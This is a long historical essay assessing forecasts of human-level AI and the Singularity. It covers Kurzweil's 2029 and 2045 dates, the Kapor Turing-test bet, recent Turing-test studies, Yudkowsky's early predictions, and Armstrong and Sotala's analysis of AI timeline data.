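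The 2045 date depends mostly on the third step. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. Getting from there to 10^26 takes 30 doublings. If the starting year is 2032, they have to fit into 13 years, or one every five months. He allowed that specialised chips and borrowed time on idle computers might raise the starting figure to 10^20, which leaves 20 doublings, or one every eight months. At the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, the date would be about 2062 from the lower figure and 2052 from the higher one, so 2045 depends on his claim that growth itself accelerates.

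At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips bought 9 × 10^13 operations per second, roughly a hundredth of what Kurzweil had expected by 2020. If the recent doubling time of 1.7 years holds, $1,000 will buy 10^26 operations per second in about 2094. His spending forecast looks more accurate, since AI chips alone were selling at a rate of about $240 billion a year.

### The threshold and the software

By Kurzweil's own numbers, machines would match the whole human race in the early 2030s. He wrote that this would not yet be the Singularity, because it would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. But AI Impacts could find no reason why matching humanity should fall short while exceeding it a billionfold should suffice. With a doubling every eight months, a threshold of a million instead of a billion would bring the date forward to about 2038, and a threshold of a thousand to about 2032.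 A billion might be a sensible upper limit, a point by which something drastic should already have happened, but that would make 2045 a latest date rather than a forecast of when it will happen.

AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compared one year's new hardware with all existing brains, when he should have counted the hardware already in use. This hardly matters, because computers last only a few years.

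The omission of software is more serious. The steps above equate calculations per second with intelligence, although Kurzweil knew that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year, and he thought it conservative to expect effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. But he never showed how long it would take to understand the brain once it could be scanned in enough detail. The 2029 date is therefore an estimate of when the hardware will be ready, and it assumes that the software will be ready too.

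The programs that now do well in Turing tests are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from brain scans. Kurzweil favoured brain scanning, but his 2001 essay also mentions a second choice much closer to what happened, a system of large neural networks that would learn by reading the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read on their own by the 2010s.

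### Does the curve bend upwards?

The engineer Dan Luu objects that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it. Part of the upward bend comes from plotting modern chips on the same curve as much older machines, which improved more slowly, and part comes from a short spurt when chip makers were racing to beat an industry schedule. Engineers widely expected that spurt to end.

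In 2001, Kurzweil agreed that shrinking transistors would stop bringing gains by 2019 at the latest, but he expected three-dimensional circuits or some other technology to continue the growth in computing power. In the comments on John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005), one reader asked why anybody should expect the trend to last another thirty years if it must stop some day. Tyler Emerson, defending Kurzweil, pointed to a century of growth through five kinds of hardware, and to calculations that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^50 operations per second.

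A distant physical limit leaves room for more growth but doesn't determine how fast engineers will get there. Kurzweil was right that computing per dollar would keep improving after 2019, but the recent doubling time is longer than the one year he reported in 2001. The data therefore support exponential growth but count against the acceleration that his 2045 prediction requires.

### Quiggin's economic objection

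Quiggin, an economist, accepted that computers would keep getting cheaper and asked how this would affect the rest of the economy. The effect depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, the elasticity is above one and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and computing becomes an almost free service in an economy that otherwise carries on as before.

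A made-up example shows how sensitive this is. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold in twenty. Over that time, total spending on computing halves if the elasticity is 0.9, doubles if it is 1.1, and rises about 32-fold if it is 1.5. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because ordinary growth of about 3 percent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one. He judged that the elasticity was slightly above one in 2005. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but thought even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

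Emerson's defence dealt with the limits of hardware and did not address this argument. Kurzweil's 2005 dialogue contains a kind of answer. He expected information technology to underlie everything of value, with desktop machines making almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. If that were true, demand for computing would be almost unlimited. But this answer assumes that computing will spread into the slow parts of the economy, which Quiggin doubted, and the desktop machines have not appeared.

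Quiggin reissued the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The next month, he applied the question to AI companies in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). Their services are getting much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than that it would take over the economy, but added that nobody could be sure. The objection applies to 2045, which is supposed to mark a transformation of human life, but not to 2029, since a machine can pass a Turing test without changing the growth rate.

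### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The 2029 date is unusually easy to check because Kurzweil bet on it against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules.

A committee of three picks three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with one computer. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must then meet two conditions:

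- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The second condition is stricter than it looks, because even a perfect imitation could fail a trial through bad luck. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the condition in only somewhat more than half of trials, although each session has at least three.

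Language models have already passed easier tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who uses internet slang, and 36 percent of the time without that persona. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23 percent of the time.

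In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a slower test in Finnish and predicted that GPT-5.2 would fail. The model had written its own instructions for playing a human. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

| | Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
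|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university's database |
| Human rivals | Three | One | One |
| To pass | Fool two judges and match two humans in rank | Judges cannot reliably pick the human | Judges do no better than chance |

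The Finnish games are closer to the bet in length, but they averaged five questions, far less than two hours of conversation. The sample is also small. The judges scored 0.03 on the study's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, so they may have been noticeably better than chance.

The skill of the judges may matter even more than the length. In the Finnish study, judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and they were wrong more often than right when they relied on style. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Jones and Bergen found that judges most often made small talk but were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. The bet's committee can choose judges who know which methods work better.

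Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested how much the set-up affects the result. An off-the-shelf model passed when judges had two minutes and a single chat window, but failed when they had five minutes, a human to compare it with and a bonus for the right answer. They also criticised Jones and Bergen for having people switch between judging and being judged, and noted that almost a quarter of the judges mistook ELIZA for a person. In another experiment they describe, which had no time limit, judges spotted the older GPT-4 Turbo 97 percent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but none of these results shows that a machine would pass the bet's interviews.

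None of them can settle the bet either, because it requires a session under its own rules. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win, and the bet was still open in October 2025. Barnett (2020) had put the question to forecasters on the website Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

Kurzweil has kept both dates. Penguin, the publisher of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), summarises its forecast as saying that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and that, by 2045, people will connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. The million measures how much people enhance their own intelligence, whereas the billion in his 2005 forecast for 2045 compared that year's new machines with the whole human race.

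### Scoring Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his record of past predictions as a reason to trust these dates. Estimates of that record's accuracy range from 7 percent to over 94 percent.

Kurzweil's own rating of his accuracy is the highest. In 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. IEEE Spectrum objected that he read his own words very generously. He had written that three-dimensional chips would be common, and counted this as correct although they were still a niche product. He also counted his prediction of displays built into glasses as correct, because some existed and he had never said that most displays would be like that.

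In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, split the 1999 book's forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements and had 34 outside volunteers rate them from true to false. They rated more than half as strongly wrong. An earlier assessment had found the predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for ten years ahead. The volunteers agreed most strongly with the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue, and all of them rejected the one about phone calls with three-dimensional images.

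Luu's figure of 7 percent comes from a different list. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited a list on Wikipedia when he claimed that 86 percent of 147 predictions were correct or nearly so. Luu found the version of that list from the time and graded it.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different sets of predictions, but people also disagree about the same ones. Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 and gave Kurzweil credit for at least half. A reader who graded the same ten gave him 10 to 20 percent. One prediction was that cables were disappearing and that keyboards, mice, printers, displays and microphones communicated wirelessly. Armstrong called this weakly true because wireless parts had become more common, while the reader called it false because most of the parts still had wires.

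Many of Kurzweil's predictions have several parts like this, so his score depends heavily on how the scorer combines them. If each of five details has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, a scorer who counts each detail separately will report about 80 percent, while one who requires all five will report about 33 percent. Vague words such as "common" and "ubiquitous" widen the gap, as does allowing a few extra years.

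Armstrong's assessments are the most useful of these because people other than Kurzweil judged the predictions and Armstrong published the data for 2019. They suggest that Kurzweil was right about half the time when predicting ten years ahead and much less often at twenty. This record is a reason for caution about 2045, which was forty years away when he chose it. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because the predictions were mostly about gadgets and social habits and so are a poor guide to how well he understood progress in AI.

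## How SIAI and Overcoming Bias took up the dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager when he read Vinge's remark that "extrapolation breaks down" at the point of superhuman intelligence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the economist Robin Hanson also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about reasoning and its errors, until Yudkowsky's work moved to the new site LessWrong in 2009. People around SIAI and the blog at first predicted dates much like Vinge's and Moravec's, but later came to distrust predictions of a single year.

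### Yudkowsky's first date

A few months after reading Vinge, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening argument from a later copy:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
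2. Once AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of their own working time.
3. The first doubling after AIs equal people therefore takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), when computing speed would in theory become infinite. This assumes that research speeds up in exact proportion to the researchers' thinking, but chip factories and experiments take time that faster thinking cannot remove.

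Yudkowsky used Moravec's method to find the starting point and got 2021. Read literally, that is a date for hardware parity, and the essay's arithmetic would put the Singularity in 2025. Yudkowsky added that he would like to do it sooner.

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, so the 2021 date may not have been in the 1996 version. A commenter on LessWrong's *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* couldn't find a copy older than one updated in 2000.

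By 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. The mistake he described was his certainty that superintelligent beings would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. He still expected them to be ethical, but was no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

### SIAI's deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed the institute that became SIAI. Its main task would be to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

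Yudkowsky set this date as a deadline, and wrote that it was not the most likely one. He based it on a forecast about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone. A superhuman AI might prevent that war if it came first.

To see which technologies could arrive first, he estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came before it.

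| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 50 percent by 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

Yudkowsky estimated that AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology and thought enough money and effort could close that gap, but he considered uploading too far behind. His target of 2005 to 2010 for a seed AI was therefore no more reliable than his nanotechnology forecast, which he had put together from experts' guesses. These included a prediction of 2015 by Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology. Yudkowsky called all the figures "best guesses" and did not show how he arrived at 2020 for AI. Neither nanotechnological weapons nor the seed AI had appeared by 2010.

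Vinge had forecast an event that he expected other people to cause. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who wants greater-than-human intelligence and works to create it. Such a person's own work can affect when it arrives, which makes their predicted date hard to score. If SIAI had built its AI in 2008, 2020 could still have been a good estimate of when AI would have arrived without SIAI.

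After SIAI opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought a small private team might be enough. His next long document for the institute, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was about whether an AI's actions would be benevolent. The LessWrong list of his publications treats everything he wrote about AI before 2006 as out of date.

### Three schools

In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people were using one word for three different ideas. LessWrong's *Singularity* page still uses his division:

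- **Accelerating change**, associated with Kurzweil, is the claim that technology improves exponentially, so that we can extend its curves into the future.
- **The event horizon**, associated with Vinge, is the claim that we cannot predict what happens after something smarter than us exists.
- **The intelligence explosion**, associated with Good, is the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine can improve itself, and that each improvement makes the next one easier.

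Only the first idea produces dates by itself, and it conflicts with the second. Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, so his curve extends sixteen years into the period when Vinge thought prediction would fail.

The third idea is conditional. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had already stated the condition in terms of a program's intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent program can make itself more efficient, which makes it more intelligent. The process takes off if every gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, and stalls if the gains shrink too quickly.

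Like Good's original argument, this condition doesn't specify a year. Two people can agree about the intelligence explosion even if one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2300. On his website, Yudkowsky says only that technology will surpass human intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale, that is".

Outsiders often missed the distinction, partly because the schools shared a conference, the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started it in 2006, and SIAI ran it every year. The science writer John Horgan admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

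### Kurzweil's list on Overcoming Bias

In December 2008, *Disappointment in the Future* (Yudkowsky, 2008) listed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for the following ten years, including computers worn as rings and earrings, dictation software that produces most text, and long-distance roads on which cars drive themselves. With a year left, Yudkowsky thought the predictions were "not looking good".

Yudkowsky warned readers not to conclude that technology is naturally slow or replace Kurzweil's picture with one of their own. He objected to the "burdensome details" in Kurzweil's forecast and asked where Kurzweil was getting them all from. Each extra detail makes a forecast more vivid but less likely to be true. He wrote that the information needed for such a forecast is often "simply not obtainable".

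The commenters could not agree on how well Kurzweil had done.

| How the commenter scored the list | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict reading | 2 of 31 right |
| Generous reading, by the same person | 9 of 31 right |
| Rough tally | About one in six |
| Half points allowed | 6 of 7 on technology, 5 of 24 on its use in society |
| General impression | Most had come true |

The fourth commenter drew the most informative distinction. Kurzweil was often right about what engineers could build and wrong about what people would want. The exception was speech recognition, where several of his predictions failed because the software was not good enough. Another commenter noticed that speech recognition was the one field in which Kurzweil was an acknowledged expert.

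Another commenter said that nobody could score the list properly because it lacked a probability for each prediction and someone else's forecasts of the same things. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether Kurzweil was overconfident, or whether he did better than an ordinary engineer would have done in 1999.

### From when to how fast

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated on the blog whether an AI would improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single project might quickly go from unimpressive to far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many firms to develop AI and to trade or copy improvements, so that the whole economy would speed up together. Neither view depended on when AI would arrive.

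In 1998 the philosopher Max More doubted that machines would jump straight from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that progress would probably stall below human level until the program understood its own design, and that it would then "snap" past people. If it did get stuck at human level, he thought it would stay there for ten years at most.

His reasoning was based on spare computing power. If the first seed AI is so badly written that it needs a hundred times the power of a brain, learning to be as efficient as a brain will free 99 percent of its hardware for further growth. If it needs only a tenth of a brain's power from the start, it has no such reserve and may have to wait for better computers. The two questions are therefore partly linked, because the later somebody finds the right program, the more powerful the available hardware is likely to be, and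 the more sudden the jump.

During the debate, Yudkowsky was more careful about feedback in research than he had been in his early essay "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018. He thought it would be badly wrong to say that the 1998 computers would return progress to its 1998 level. Human engineers do much of the work, so better tools speed up only part of it. The doublings in the early essay require the researchers themselves to run on the faster machines.

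Hanson estimated dates from economic history. In a 2000 paper, he fitted two million years of world production with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and each multiplied production by a few hundred before the next took over.

Hanson estimated the date from the second pattern. Growth of a few hundredfold takes about eight doublings, which is about 120 years if the industrial economy doubles every 15 years or so. Much of that time had passed, so Hanson thought a new mode might appear within the next century. The first pattern implies that the economy would then double about every eight weeks, a hundredth of the current 15 years. Hanson considered machine intelligence a likely cause of such a change, but he used no facts about computers or brains in the calculation.

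The weakness of Hanson's model is that its three modes provide only two past transitions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. If Protestantism was both essential to the industrial revolution and a historical accident, industry could have arrived centuries later, and the pattern would be a coincidence. They judged that the model conflicts with many plausible views of this kind. Moore's law did better because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

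### From single years to probabilities

Some enthusiasts wanted a more precise date than Vinge offered. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge told an audience about fans who had formed a "2014 Club", and added with a smile that the exact date was May 13. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky was more cautious about dating nanotechnology, giving a 95 percent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 percent chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015.

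SIAI applied this approach to AI in about 2009 with a website called The Uncertain Future. Visitors gave their own probabilities for separate questions, such as how fast computers would improve and how much computing power a human-level machine would need. The site combined the answers into a probability of human-level AI by each year.

A hypothetical visitor might be 80 percent sure that the hardware will be ready by 2040, and think that if it is, there is a 50 percent chance the software will be too. The chance of AI by 2040 is then 40 percent. This estimate is no more reliable than the two guesses behind it, but anyone who disagrees can see which guess to dispute. Readers can't do this with Kurzweil's 2029 date, because he did not give a probability that the software would be ready.

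The word "timeline" changed meaning over the same period. Yudkowsky called his 1999 plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning a sequence of steps for changing the future. Armstrong and Sotala used "AI timeline predictions" for predictions of when a machine would have abilities comparable to a person's. By 2016 Muehlhauser was using the shorter phrase "AI timelines".

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

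Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of SIAI, studied 257 predictions about AI that two SIAI researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions included a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI has had no such practice. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady work that can be scheduled, from "insight", which can't be scheduled. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would not try to predict when it will be solved. Forecasts like Moravec's treat AI as grind, so they are sound only if AI needs no new ideas.

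To compare the 95 forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. This discarded the uncertainty that The Uncertain Future was meant to record. The midpoint rule turns Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so his forecast counts as a failure even though four years of the window remain.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. The first is the Maes-Garreau law, named by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, which holds that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected death, so there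 is little sign of the law.

The second explanation is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, close enough to attract interest but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the forecast. They found some support for this, as 34 of the 95 forecasts put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts. This became their best-known conclusion, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that the error came from a misunderstanding about how he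 had coded the data. He pointed out that Grace could catch it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong redid the comparison with groups based on what the forecasters did for a living.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
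| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People trying to build general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or people who expect early success may be more likely to choose that work.

Another of the 2012 comparisons is weak for a different reason. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that newer ones shared the same faults. But a forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 42 years. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to be fairly short-range, whatever the forecasters' reasoning.

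### Who made the forecasts

The cluster at around twenty years would mean more if the forecasters had reached it independently. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals from an edited version of the same collection and found that about 70 percent came from three sources:

- 5 were by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971.
- 18 were by a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.
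- 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012.

The eighteen futurists, including Yudkowsky, discussed the Singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or regularly corresponded with people who did. Their estimates were not independent, because they read the same books and argued with each other. If several of them started from Moravec's hardware curve, their agreement partly repeats his calculation.

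Kruel's interviews covered a wider range of people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. People working for his institute assembled the collection, and they included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different dates.
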